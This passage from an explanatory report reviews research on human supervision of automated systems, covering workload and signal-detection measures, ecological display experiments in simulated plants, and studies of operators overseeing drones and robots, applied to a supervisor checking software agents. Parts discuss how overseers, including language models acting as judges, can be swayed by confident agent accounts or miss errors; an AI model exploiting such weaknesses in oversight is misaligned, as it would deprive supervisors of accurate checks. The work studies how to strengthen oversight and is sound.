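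The main alternative to a questionnaire is a *secondary task*, a simple extra job such as pressing a key whenever a light comes on. If people get slower at it, the researcher infers that the main task has left them less spare capacity. This method tracks workload from moment to moment, but the secondary task adds to the load, and someone who takes it seriously may neglect the main one. The results also depend on which secondary task is used. The psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed that tasks interfere less when they use different senses, so a supervisor reading a log might answer spoken questions easily and still have no visual attention left for a second screen.

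Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, used both kinds of measure with people controlling unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. Awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose. But for half of the participants awareness was related to only one of the two workload measures, and for another 30 per cent to neither. A claim that a display "reduces workload" needs to specify which kind, and a result on one measure alone is weak evidence for it.

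### Counting hits and false alarms

Researchers usually measure error detection by planting errors. They take results they know to be good, add errors to some of them, mix these with the rest, and ask people to accept or reject each one. But researchers can plant only errors they have thought of, and those may be easier to spot than the ones agents make.

A supervisor can also reject bad work for the wrong reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in an experiment with five language models as overseers instead of people. The models judged recommendations, such as a French restaurant that had to meet a budget. Each of the 19 tasks came in a correct version and a version that broke one requirement. When the models rejected a bad recommendation, they named the requirement that was actually broken 98 per cent of the time. Experiments with people need the same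 check, because a supervisor might reject Ines's migration over an ugly column name without noticing the real problem.

The share of decisions that a person gets right, their accuracy, mixes two things together: how well they can tell good results from bad ones, and how willing they are to reject. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on perception, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as the framework for human oversight of AI. Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of bad results that the supervisor rejects, and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of good results that they reject. The formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out for a different problem, are:

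*sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity is 0 for someone who rejects good and bad results equally often, and rises as the person separates them better. The criterion is 0 for someone with no leaning either way. When rejecting a bad result counts as a hit, a positive criterion means that the person needs a lot of evidence before rejecting, and so accepts readily. The sign flips if a researcher counts accepting a good result as a hit instead, so readers have to check which convention a paper uses.

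In this invented example, a company gives its supervisors a full log of each agent's work, then replaces it with a short summary under a green tick. They check 1,000 results with each display, including 100 bad ones.

| | Log | Summary with a tick |
|---|---|---|
| Bad results rejected, out of 100 | 77 | 50 |
| Good results rejected, out of 900 | 204 | 60 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 773 | 890 |
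| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | 0.75 |

For the log, the hit rate is 0.77 and the false-alarm rate is 204/900, or 0.227. Their *z* values are 0.74 and −0.75, so d′ is 0.74 + 0.75 = 1.49 and c is almost 0. For the summary, the rates are 0.50 and 0.067, with *z* values of 0 and −1.50, so d′ is 1.50 and c is 0.75.

The rise in accuracy from 77 to 89 per cent does not show that the summary helps supervisors check agents' work. They tell good results from bad exactly as well as before, but they accept results more readily, which is usually right because nine in ten are good. They now let through 50 bad results instead of 23. Approving all 1,000 results without opening any would give even higher accuracy, at 90 per cent. If half the results were bad, the same rates of accepting good and bad results would give 77 per cent accuracy with the log and 72 per cent with the summary.

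The summary might still be the right choice. It leads the company to accept 27 more bad results but spares it 144 needless rejections, so it is better if accepting one bad result does less harm than about five needless rejections. A company can only judge this if hits and false alarms are reported separately.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a criterion shift of this sort in real data. They had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the ways of presenting the help. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to agree that the theme was there than people without AI. People who got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation did not differ significantly from those without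 AI in how much evidence they needed.

### Confidence and speed

Some experiments also ask people how sure they are. A supervisor's confidence is well *calibrated* if the results they call 90 per cent certain are right 90 per cent of the time. If Ines is 90 per cent sure of each of 40 results and 28 of them (70 per cent) are right, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration matters because her confidence determines which results she opens and which she accepts unopened.

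A supervisor can be perfectly calibrated and still detect no errors. If one result in ten is bad, this happens when the supervisor gives every result a 90 per cent chance of being good without looking at any. The *Brier score* partly accounts for this. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one, and lower is better. The supervisor who never looks scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. One who gives the good results a 95 per cent chance and the bad ones 50 per cent scores 0.027.

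Display studies often report how fast people find things, which is easy to measure but can be mistaken for a measure of error detection. In a lookup task the researcher supplies the question. Asked which database the phone-number script ran against, Ines could search the log and answer in ten seconds. At 11:40 nobody asks her. To catch the skipped rehearsal she has to think of the question herself, and a search box doesn't help with that. SPAM's response times have the same limit. Decision speed is no better as a measure. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people given only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision, against 48.5 for those exploring the evidence, and were no better at telling true themes from false ones. People can be quick with a display because it makes errors plain or because it makes them stop looking.

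### Whether the displays carry the same information

In 1987, Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon distinguished two ways in which displays can be equivalent. Two displays are *informationally equivalent* if a person could work out everything in one from the other. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to work out from one is quick and easy to work out from the other. Ines's log in time order and the same 160 entries grouped by database are informationally but not computationally equivalent, because she can see at once in the grouped version that there is no group for the copy.

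Her log and the agent's self-report fail the stricter test at the start because the report leaves out information she needs. If people catch the skipped rehearsal with the log but miss it with the report, the experiment shows that the omission matters, not that logs are a better form than prose. To compare form, the report would need to include the line "no command ran against the copy". For the leaking tank, the shape should be compared with a line of text that states how many litres are missing. Equal information isn't always the goal, since designers choose summaries for what they leave out, but an experimenter has to decide whether to test the selection of information or its form.

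Chen and colleagues' experiment contains one manipulation of each kind. In the first, they kept the recommendation and customer reviews fixed and varied only the assistant's account of how it had reached its answer, from no account to eight steps in which it claimed to verify every requirement. The models still caught at least 99 per cent of the bad recommendations, but some rejected more of the correct ones when the account was longer. The most susceptible model rejected 58 per cent of correct recommendations with no account and 96 per cent with a detailed one. In the second, they labelled each review with the restaurant it described. The labels added information, because a model could not otherwise tell which restaurant a complaint was about, and they sharply reduced false alarms. The models caught nearly every error, but the review that exposed it was always on the screen, so the experiment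 can't show whether a confident account would help to hide an error that is harder to find.

### How busy, how rare, how practised, how many

Many experiments keep participants busy, but testing whether a board's advantage over a log grows with workload requires varying how busy they are. Suppose people each supervising three agents catch 50 per cent of errors with a log and 80 per cent with a board. The board is better, but it might have been 30 points better with one agent too. The experiment has to test both displays at both levels of load, and also measure workload to confirm that the harder level was harder.

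The errors that people are asked to find are usually much more common in experiments than at work. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. Real searches can be harder still because targets can be even rarer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the rate of targets well below 1 per cent in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

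Researchers disagree about the cause. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rare targets usually lower false alarms as well as hits, which suggests that people shift their criterion and also give up searching sooner. Some of the misses may be due to haste, because in another experiment people who could correct their last answer caught their own mistakes. The effect may differ when people watch a continuous stream, which is closer to following live agents. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that rare targets brought slower responses and more misses but no change in false alarms, although there were only between 1.3 and 6.4 false alarms per session, which left little room for a drop.

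Whether laboratory results apply to real work depends on why people miss more errors when errors are rare. If rarity only shifts their criterion for calling a result bad, then sensitivity measured with half of the results bad should carry over to real work. If people also stop looking sooner, it will not, and sensitivity should drop most for displays that need patient reading. Testing at realistic error rates takes a long time. With one bad result in a hundred, a participant would have to check 2,000 results to meet 20 bad ones, which would take 133 hours at four minutes each. Most experimenters therefore make errors common, so their hit rates are probably too high for real work, even where they rank the displays correctly.

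Practice also changes how displays rank. Everyone in Benk and Miller's study got better at telling true themes from false ones between the ten practice rounds and the ten test rounds, and the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation improved most. Some of the groups with recommendations came to require less evidence. A short experiment therefore favours displays that take little learning, and ecological displays are the most likely to be underrated. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments on checking information that an AI had extracted. Both the information people got before the task and the design of the display during it changed how well they caught errors.

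The number of planted errors and the number of participants both limit what an experiment can find. Someone who catches every planted error has a hit rate of 1, for which *z* is infinite, so researchers commonly subtract half an error from the number caught. Four out of four then becomes 3.5 out of 4, with a *z* of 1.15, and 20 out of 20 becomes 19.5 out of 20, with a *z* of 1.96. The sensitivity calculated for a perfect record therefore depends heavily on how many errors the researcher planted.

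The papers that Bakdash and colleagues analysed had a median of 24 participants. If the true correlation between awareness and performance is 0.29, a study of that size has a 41 per cent chance of detecting it, and raising the chance to 80 per cent would take about 72 people. But a paper that tests three such correlations, the median number, has about an 80 per cent chance of at least one significant result if the tests are independent. A small study that finds no difference between a log and a board is therefore weak evidence that they are equal. One significant result among several measures is also weak evidence of a difference.

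## Experiments in simulated factories and plants

In a simulator, researchers can run the same plant behind two different displays, introduce a fault and know exactly what went wrong and when. This makes simulated plants well suited to testing whether people catch faults better when they can see them than when they have to work them out from letters and numbers. However, the experiments often have small samples, and many of the researchers helped develop the method they were testing.

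### A factory under time pressure

Ecological displays often combine direct perception with direct manipulation, so when one works well, it is hard to know which of the two is responsible. Kevin Bennett and colleagues separated them in a study published in 2022. They simulated a flexible manufacturing system, a group of computer-controlled machines that can switch between making different parts. Participants supervised the factory and had to keep up its daily production.

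The team built four interfaces. The first showed the state of production graphically and let people act directly on the objects on the screen. The second had only the graphics, the third had only the direct manipulation, and the fourth had neither. The interfaces without graphics used letters and numbers instead. Comparing only the first and fourth could have shown that the two features together helped, but not which one was responsible.

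Six graduate students took part, over eight sessions and 32 simulated shifts. The researchers raised the pressure as the shifts went on by cutting slack time, the time left in a shift beyond what production needs. Suppose a factory runs eight-hour shifts. If meeting its targets takes seven hours of machine time, the machines can stand idle for an hour. If it takes seven hours and 45 minutes, the factory will miss its targets when a supervisor overlooks a stopped machine for 20 minutes.

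The researchers then counted the statistically significant results in favour of each interface. The one with both features had 32, and the other three had 28 between them. If all four had been equally good, each would have had about 15. The researchers interpreted the effects as additive, meaning that each feature helped and the benefits added up.

A count of significant results shows how often an interface did better but not by how much. The 32 favourable results are also not independent, because measures from the same shift tend to be correlated. For example, a supervisor who keeps the machines busy will probably make more parts and finish them sooner.

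Six people is also a very small sample. If two interfaces were equally good, and each person had an even chance of doing better with either, all six would still do better with the same one in 2 × (1/2)⁶ of experiments, or about 3 per cent. At least five of the six would do so in 22 per cent. A test that used only the direction of each person's result would therefore need all six to agree to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. Repeating the task over many shifts gives a more reliable average for each of the six, but it can't show how other people would perform.

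A preliminary study had given weaker results. The later experiment may have been better at revealing a real difference, or its result may have been partly luck. Two small studies are not enough to tell.

The simulation also paused while participants entered their inputs. In a real factory the machines keep running, so slow input reduces production. The pause removed that loss, which probably made direct manipulation look less useful than it is. It may also have helped the participants who read letters and numbers, if they used the pauses to catch up. Because time pressure rose over the same shifts in which participants were gaining practice, the experiment can't cleanly separate the two effects. It is still one of the few display experiments with both eight sessions of practice and a deliberate increase in load.

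### Six months with two water tanks

The best-known test plant for ecological displays is DURESS, a simulation that accompanied the original papers on the method. Pumps and valves feed two tanks of heated water, and the operator must hold each tank at its set temperature while meeting the demand for water. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente had students run a later version, DURESS II, for six months. One group used an ecological interface and the other used a piping and instrumentation diagram, the standard engineering drawing of pipes, valves and meters. The groups swapped interfaces at the end.

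Both groups started the plant up, tuned it, shut it down and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. According to *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* (1995), people with the ecological interface detected and compensated for faults faster, and diagnosed them more accurately. These are the results that matter most for a supervisor. The participants had six months of practice, so the objection that display experiments test beginners doesn't apply here.

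The two groups performed more similarly in normal operation. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente reported in 1996 that average start-up times differed little, although the people using the conventional diagram were more erratic. Operators who have started the same plant many times work mostly from habit, so a better display helps them less.

Individual differences were substantial, so the ecological interface did not guarantee that a particular person would do well. Borst, Visser and colleagues note that the students in these six-month studies gained skill and knowledge, and that the studies reported several limitations. The plant was also unusually favourable to the method, because its designers had used it to demonstrate the method. The ecological interface displayed more information than the piping diagram, since it showed the balance of mass and energy in each tank, which operators using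 the diagram had to work out.

### Expected and unexpected faults in a nuclear control room

The most realistic of these experiments took place at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. Its simulator copied a working nuclear power station, and the researchers recruited six crews of licensed operators from that station. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) reported the operators' performance in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the new displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern six turbine operators.

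The operators worked with three sets of displays. The traditional set reproduced the station's old wall panels on computer screens. The advanced set kept the same plant diagrams, to which process experts had added some graphics and small trend lines. The ecological set followed Vicente and Rasmussen's method. The alarms and controls looked the same in all three.

After six hours of training and a one-hour refresher, each crew went through six scenarios over two days. The plant's written procedures covered the fault in only three of them. In the others, the operators had to work out for themselves what was wrong. Each crew monitored the plant for five to ten minutes before the first alarm, then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with the problem. An expert scored what the operators did against solutions written beforehand, giving up to three points for each item.

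Averaged over all conditions, the type of display made no significant difference. The ecological displays had a marked advantage only in monitoring before the first alarm when the fault was unexpected, meaning that no procedure covered it. That advantage disappeared once the alarm had sounded. With expected faults, the displays performed about equally both before and after the alarm.

That pattern fits the method's purpose of helping with unforeseen events. The time before the first alarm also most closely matches Ines's position at 11:40, when nothing has prompted her to suspect the phone-number agent. But the theory also predicted an advantage after the alarm, and there was none. Lau and colleagues suggest this may be because operators at that stage do less problem-solving and more carrying out of plans they have already made, and because the ecological displays offered no new way of operating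 the controls.

The evidence for the advantage is thin. Each operator had one scenario for each combination of display and fault type, so the main finding compares six monitoring periods on the ecological displays with six on each of the others. The result was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02), and the combined effect of display, fault type and phase accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in scores. The scores measured how closely operators followed the experts' solutions, which is broader than whether they noticed the fault.

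Before comparing the displays, the researchers statistically controlled for workload, as rated by the operators. On one item of the scale, operators rated how far vague or ambiguous displays had made the work difficult, so the ratings partly measured the displays. Controlling for them could have hidden some of the benefit the researchers were looking for. Both newer sets of displays had better workload ratings than the traditional set, which a busy supervisor would count as a benefit in itself.

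The same experiment measured situation awareness, which Burns and colleagues (2008) reported separately. The ecological displays supported better awareness in scenarios the plant's designers had not planned for, where operators couldn't rely on procedures. The advantage did not appear in scenarios with procedures. Burns and colleagues concluded that ecological displays need support from task-based displays, which help people follow known steps, when work follows procedures.

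*Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Kwok, 2007) drew a more modest conclusion about the same operators, who came from the Forsmark 3 station in Sweden. It found that operators new to the ecological displays reached levels of awareness comparable to those with traditional displays. The two accounts are compatible if the advantage exists only for unexpected faults, because averaging over all the scenarios would dilute it. Comparable awareness is still a good result after seven hours of training. But the two accounts also show how much conclusions from this small dataset depend on which scenarios the analyst looks at.

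Later work is more favourable to ecological displays. Anokhin (2017) describes a series of experiments at nuclear power plants in which these displays considerably reduced operators' mental load, reaction time and error rate.

### Refinery operators and fault diagnosis

Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, also studied professional operators in an industrial simulator of a petrochemical process. They had to watch for several types of abnormal event, diagnose them and respond. Some used the plant's current displays. Others used an ecological interface that was based only on an analysis of the plant, as Vicente and Rasmussen recommended. A third interface combined that analysis with an analysis of the operators' tasks.

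Operators using either ecological interface finished their trials faster and took fewer control actions than those using the current displays. Only the combined interface, which included information about tasks, also led to better diagnoses and performance scores. Operators may act less often because they are running the plant more smoothly, so the first two gains are weak evidence that they would catch more mistakes. The gain in diagnosis is more relevant to supervision.

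For Ines, the balance of phone entries corresponds to Jamieson's analysis of the plant, and the four-box board to the analysis of tasks. Jamieson's result, like the advice of Burns and colleagues, suggests that she should have both, because the board would show the missing rehearsal even if the script lost nothing.

### When a shape is no better than bars

People often conclude from ecological displays that designers should merge several readings into a single shape. In an *object display*, for example, three readings set the size and form of one triangle. Object displays were based on the theory that people take in one object more easily than several, and so find it easier to judge readings they have to combine.

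Sanderson and colleagues (1989) found that separate bars can be better than a triangle for helping people detect failures in a simple simulated system. The bars did better when the researchers arranged them so that their tops formed a straight line as long as the system was healthy. A failure visibly broke the line.

The display therefore needs a pattern that appears when things are normal and visibly breaks when they aren't, whether or not it draws the data as one object. The rectangle for the leaking tank has such a pattern because its sides are upright only while the water balances. A row of bars can have one too.

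Many dashboards look graphical but fail this test. Suppose a designer gave Ines a radar chart for each agent, with spokes for commands run, files changed, tests passed, time taken and cost. The chart joins the five values into a polygon, but no particular polygon means that a run went well. A large refactoring and a botched migration could produce the same one. Ines would have to learn what each corner stood for and reason about it, as with five numbers.

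### When the sensors are wrong

An operator can doubt a single suspicious number, but a shape combines several readings, so one bad reading distorts the whole picture and may make it harder to tell which part is false. The tank from the earlier example, which takes in 10 litres a second and lets out 6, shows two ways this can happen. The top edge of the figure is the inflow, and the bottom edge is the outflow plus the rate at which the tank is filling.

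| Situation | Top edge | Bottom edge | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tank, all sensors working | 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 | Rectangle |
| Leak of 1.5 litres a second, all sensors working | 10 | 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 | Leaning sides |
| Sound tank, level gauge stuck | 10 | 6 + 0 = 6 | Sides leaning further than with the leak |
| Leak of 1.5 litres a second, no inflow meter | 8.5 (calculated) | 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 | Rectangle |

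A stuck gauge produces a false alarm, which wastes time but at least sends somebody to look. The last row shows a worse failure. Plants don't measure everything, and a display program can calculate a missing value from the others. Here it assumes that inflow equals what leaves the tank plus what stays in it, so it draws an inflow of 8.5. Because the calculation relies on the law that the shape is meant to check, the shape can no longer show a violation. It looks to the operator as though someone has turned the pumps down a little.

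Reising and Sanderson (2004) used a simulated pasteurising plant to test how ecological displays perform with fewer sensors. An ecological display helped people diagnose failures when the plant had a full set of sensors, but this advantage disappeared with a minimal set. Designers of such displays may therefore have to pay for more sensors as well as better graphics. In aviation, researchers at Delft University of Technology also cite concerns about how ecological displays perform when sensor information is incorrect.

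The programs that feed a supervisor's display do for software agents what pressure gauges do in a plant. Ines's balance of phone entries shows that 400 are missing only if the program counts the converted entries in the new column. If the program instead subtracts the 700 set aside from the original 18,000, it draws 17,300, and the edges match no matter how many entries the script has destroyed. The two versions of the display would look identical when no entries were missing, so to know which one she has, Ines would need to be able to drill down from the shape to the source of each number.

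### Better information or better pictures

In most of these experiments, the ecological display included quantities that the comparison display left out, and it drew them as shapes. Either difference could explain a gain, and supporters of the method disagree about which matters more.

*Content versus graphics in the ecological design of interfaces* (2000) argues that ecological interface design is a theory of what an interface should contain and offers little or no guidance on how it should look. *Usability Evaluation of an Ecological Interface for Process Control Health Monitoring* (Upton, Doherty and O'Regan, 2007) also found the method's visual principles abstract and sometimes hard to apply. Similarly, Vicente's 2002 review, *Ecological Interface Design: Progress and Challenges*, found that the method consistently led designers to identify information that existing displays lacked, and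 that it improved problem-solving performance compared with industry's usual approaches.

van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, describe the older control rooms differently. In their account these interfaces typically held all the necessary data but did not organise it so that the important constraints stood out. That would make the arrangement the main improvement. The two accounts differ partly over what counts as information. A patient operator can work out the leaking tank's missing 1.5 litres a second from its meters, so whether a designer who displays that figure has added information or only rearranged it depends on the definition.

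Two of the experiments suggest that a display's content matters more than its form, at least for understanding what has gone wrong. In the nuclear study, the advanced displays added graphics and trend lines to the old plant diagrams, but did not support monitoring for unexpected faults as well as the ecological displays did. In Jamieson's study, both new interfaces were ecological, but only the one with additional information about tasks improved diagnosis. The factory study is the best evidence that form matters, because it compared graphics directly with letters and numbers, with and without direct manipulation.

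A cleaner test would compare the ordinary readings, the readings with the calculated result added as a line of text, and the same result drawn as a shape. The difference in performance between the first two would measure the value of the information, and the difference between the last two would measure the value of the form. In a display for agents, a line of text is much easier to build than a shape, so it would be useful to know how much of the benefit the text alone provides.

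Studies of "ecological" displays are harder to pool because some of the displays may share little beyond that label. McIlroy and Stanton, in *Ecological Interface Design Two Decades On*, found that 40 per cent of the applications they reviewed did not cite Rasmussen's distinction between skills, rules and knowledge, although it is one of the two foundations of ecological interface design and the one that guides visual form. Designers also combined the method with other kinds of analysis in different ways. Borst and colleagues expect the word "ecological" to become redundant as designers concentrate on helping people think productively about their work.

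In the most recent of the three reviews, *Ecological Interface Design: Thirty-Plus Years of Refinement, Progress, and Potential* (2019), Bennett and Flach call the method remarkably successful in work governed by physical laws, such as process control. Both have spent much of their careers on the method, and their review was targeted rather than exhaustive. Even so, they concluded that researchers had largely ignored work governed by people's intentions, such as searching for information. Writing code to a specification is mostly work of that kind. The factory study, published three years later, falls somewhere between the two. A production target reflects what a manager wants, but each machine's speed and capacity set hard limits on how it can be met, and a designer can draw those limits in advance.

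## Experiments on supervising robots and vehicles

In the plant experiments, each operator supervised one plant or factory. Drone and robot researchers can make a supervisor busier by adding another machine, which brings their experiments closer to Ines's situation with her three agents. They have also tried more kinds of display, including maps, video, vibrating vests and software that gives reasons for its advice.

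### How many vehicles one person can supervise

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compares simulator experiments in which one person controlled several vehicles. (A UAV is an unmanned aerial vehicle, or drone.) For each experiment, it lists the largest number of vehicles that operators handled acceptably.

| Vehicles | What the software did besides keeping them in the air | Most per person |
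|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance drones | Nothing more | 1 |
| The same drones | Steered them, or sounded alerts | 2 |
| Drones, in two separate projects | Proposed plans for the operator to approve | 4 |
| Armed drones attacking air defences | Helped with routes and suggested options | 5 |
| Munitions that search for their own targets | Navigated and coordinated the attack | 8 |
| Airliners under air traffic control | Proposed changes that the controller could veto | 11 |
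| Cruise missiles | Navigated, and proposed new targets for approval | 12 |

The numbers rise with the amount of work the software does, but they are rough because the missions differed and, in most of the experiments, an expert observer judged whether performance was acceptable. For the armed drones, a later model that penalised fuel use, missed targets and delays predicted that one person would do best with two to four drones, and clearly worse with more than about five.

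In a cruise-missile experiment, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, their situation awareness and their scores on three performance measures fell significantly. The drop was linked to how much of the time operators were busy, with 70 per cent suggested as the danger point.

Heather Ruff and colleagues varied how many drones each operator supervised, up to four, and who made the decisions. In one arrangement, the software proposed an action and waited for approval, while in another it went ahead unless the operator vetoed the action in time. Approval gave the best performance, awareness ratings and trust in their 2002 experiment, but a follow-up found no difference. Performance and trust fell when the software was less reliable, especially when each operator had more drones.

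Requiring operators to approve the software's proposals doesn't prevent overreliance. In one of the other four-drone projects, operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and they destroyed more objects that weren't targets when the software did more of the work. A power to veto can fail too. During the Iraq war, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system had about 15 seconds to veto an automatic launch, and the system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues note that the crews' displays were confusing and often wrong.

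### A table against a timeline

Most capacity experiments compare amounts of automation, which tells us little about displays. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, varied both the automation and the display. Twelve people, nine of them officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated drones with a schedule of targets to attack. They had to change the plan when something unexpected happened, fire within set time windows and answer a commander's questions by chat. Everyone did one 30-minute session with 7 unexpected events and another with 13.

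Each person had one of four displays, so only three people used each:

- a text table of every drone's targets, time windows and expected arrivals
- a coloured timeline with the same information
- the timeline with highlighting on periods when several drones would need attention at once, plus advice on which attack to delay
- the timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

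The comparison between the table and the timeline is unusual because both displays showed the same information. Suppose a drone will reach its target at 10:42, but its window closes at 10:40. With the table, the operator has to find and compare the two times, while on the timeline the operator sees a black mark past the end of a red block. In theory, the timeline should help most in the busier session.

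In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell report overall scores from the same experiment and found no significant difference between the table and the timeline in either session. But with only three people per display, the experiment was very unlikely to detect one. Even if all three people with the timeline had beaten all three with the table, a test based on ranking alone would have put the probability of so lopsided a result arising by chance at 10 per cent, because it occurs in 2 of the 20 ways to divide six people into two groups of three.

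The experiment also included a simple test of error detection. Occasionally a message in the chat window announced that a target should no longer be attacked, and operators who missed the message might destroy the target anyway. They destroyed seven wrong targets in at most 36 chances in the busier session (at least 19 per cent) and one in at most 24 chances in the quieter session (at least 4 per cent). The groups with the text table and with automatic firing destroyed more wrong targets than the other two groups, but the difference was not significant. The group with automatic firing also scored highest on questions about the current situation, so here too greater awareness did not come with better error detection.

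### Waiting for someone to notice

Cummings and Mitchell also measured how long drones waited for help. On average, a drone waited 35 seconds while the operator dealt with another drone, and 82 seconds while the operator solved its problem. Waits were longest, averaging 264 seconds, when a drone needed help but the operator had not noticed and was not working on anything else. These waits made up 63 per cent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. In some of these cases, an operator had forgotten to fire and left a drone circling, or had let one fly into a danger zone.

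The researchers identified these periods from mouse clicks, which can't distinguish someone who has missed a problem from someone who is thinking about it. Even so, most of the delay doesn't look like a shortage of time. They added waiting to the fan-out formula, which estimates how many machines one person can run:

*fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

With 12 minutes of neglect time and 4 of interaction, Ines could run 12 / 4 + 1 = 4 agents. If each agent also waited 4 minutes before she noticed that it had stopped, she could run 12 / (4 + 4) + 1 = 2.5. In the experiment, including such waits reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. The reduction was smallest for the group whose software did the firing.

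A screen that puts stopped sessions at the top, as Anthropic's agent view does, should reduce this kind of waiting. It would not have helped with the phone-number agent, which kept working without stopping for input.

When operators became overloaded, some concentrated on fewer drones. One worked with two at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to keep up with all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, and missed six targets. These are only two cases, but a supervisor with too many agents might do better to pause some of them.

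### Highlighting and advice that made things worse

In *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee found that people using the display with highlighting and advice scored worst in the busier session, significantly lower than people using the plain timeline (*p* = 0.027). People with the advice also asked for far more delays to their attacks, though they had been told to do so sparingly. Many were trying to resolve conflicts 10 or 15 minutes away, which the software predicted poorly, while drones needed immediate attention.

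The highlighting made future conflicts stand out more than late arrivals, which were also on the timeline but easy to miss. The paper describes a cycle in which operators noticed a highlighted conflict, requested a delay, became busier as a result and then relied even more on whatever stood out. A similar cycle could affect Ines if her screen flagged every minor warning from a test run in red.

The redesign, based on the principles of direct perception, replaced the highlighting with one shape for each drone. In *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management* (Cummings and Brzezinski, 2010), a drone with no schedule problems has a plain grey rectangle. Triangles grow out of the rectangle as problems appear, on the left for late arrivals and on the right for attacks that clash. Their height shows how many targets are involved, with high-priority targets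 at the top. An operator can use the triangles to spot the drone with the worst schedule problems.

Operators could also tick a target to see, in yellow, which problems a delay might cause. One version showed the effects on that drone only, and another on all four. People with the single-drone version performed better and had higher situation awareness, with no significant difference in workload, although the researchers had thought a view of the whole mission might well be better. Both versions used the same shapes, so this result is about how much information to include.

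### A visible fault that people still miss

In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice a visible fault. They had 21 people, mostly students, watch three or six simulated robots following planned paths on a map. Every five seconds, the software sent one robot off its path at an angle of 15 degrees. Participants could steer it back. If nobody did so within six seconds, the robot either corrected itself or stopped.

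In half of the sessions, the only sign of trouble was the robot leaving its line on the map, while in the other half an orange icon also appeared next to its name in a list. Without the icon, people took about 1.0 second longer to respond when supervising three robots and 2.1 seconds longer when supervising six. With six robots, a median of two stopped per session without icons and none with them. With three, the icons made no significant difference to how many stopped.

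The map already showed the fault directly to anyone looking at the right spot. But with more robots, people had more spots to check, although robots left their paths just as often. The icons gathered the faults into one short list, and their benefit grew with the number of robots, as theory predicts for a display that people can take in quickly.

However, the program that sent the robots off course also controlled the icons, so it did not have to detect the errors. The sessions lasted two and a half minutes, and nobody tested what happens when a warning fails to appear. People tended to fixate on the warnings, so the harm from a missing one might well have outweighed the benefit of the warnings.

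### Video, maps and swarms

A robot's camera gives the operator a live view of what is in front of the lens, but the operator has to work out where that is. Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007) combined the video, a map and the robot's position in one three-dimensional scene, with the video placed where the camera was pointing. In a series of experiments with simulated and real robots, people drove the robots better with this display than with the standard layout, which shows the video, map and position side by side.

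An earlier study by Nielsen and Goodrich found that video was sometimes more useful than a map and sometimes less. Integrating the two helped navigation more than placing them side by side. Integration seems to help by sparing operators the work of matching two pictures, which doesn't mean that video or maps are better in themselves. Driving also differs from supervision, because a driver looks at the display all the time and soon discovers a wrong turn.

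Task lists can become a problem as a team of robots grows. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes an interface built for a team in the Subterranean Challenge, a US military research competition in which one person directed robots exploring tunnels and caves. The team's first software assistant showed the supervisor's tasks in a scrolling list, with the four most urgent at the top. A mission with four robots had about 60 tasks during setup and launch. At that rate, six robots would have about 90, and the list would still put only four at the top. The list also worked badly when the supervisor had to postpone a task and do things out of order.

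The new version put each robot's tasks beside its health readings, next to a three-dimensional map. It also hid most of each robot's more than 30 readings until they were needed. The team automated more of the tasks at the same time, so the competition results can't show how much the new layout contributed.

With hundreds of robots, even one line per robot is too much. Roundtree, Adams and colleagues compared a display that drew every robot in a swarm with one that summarised each swarm's activity in a single abstract icon. Operators did better overall with the abstract icons. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the value of such designs depends on the task, the size of the team and the goals of the mission.

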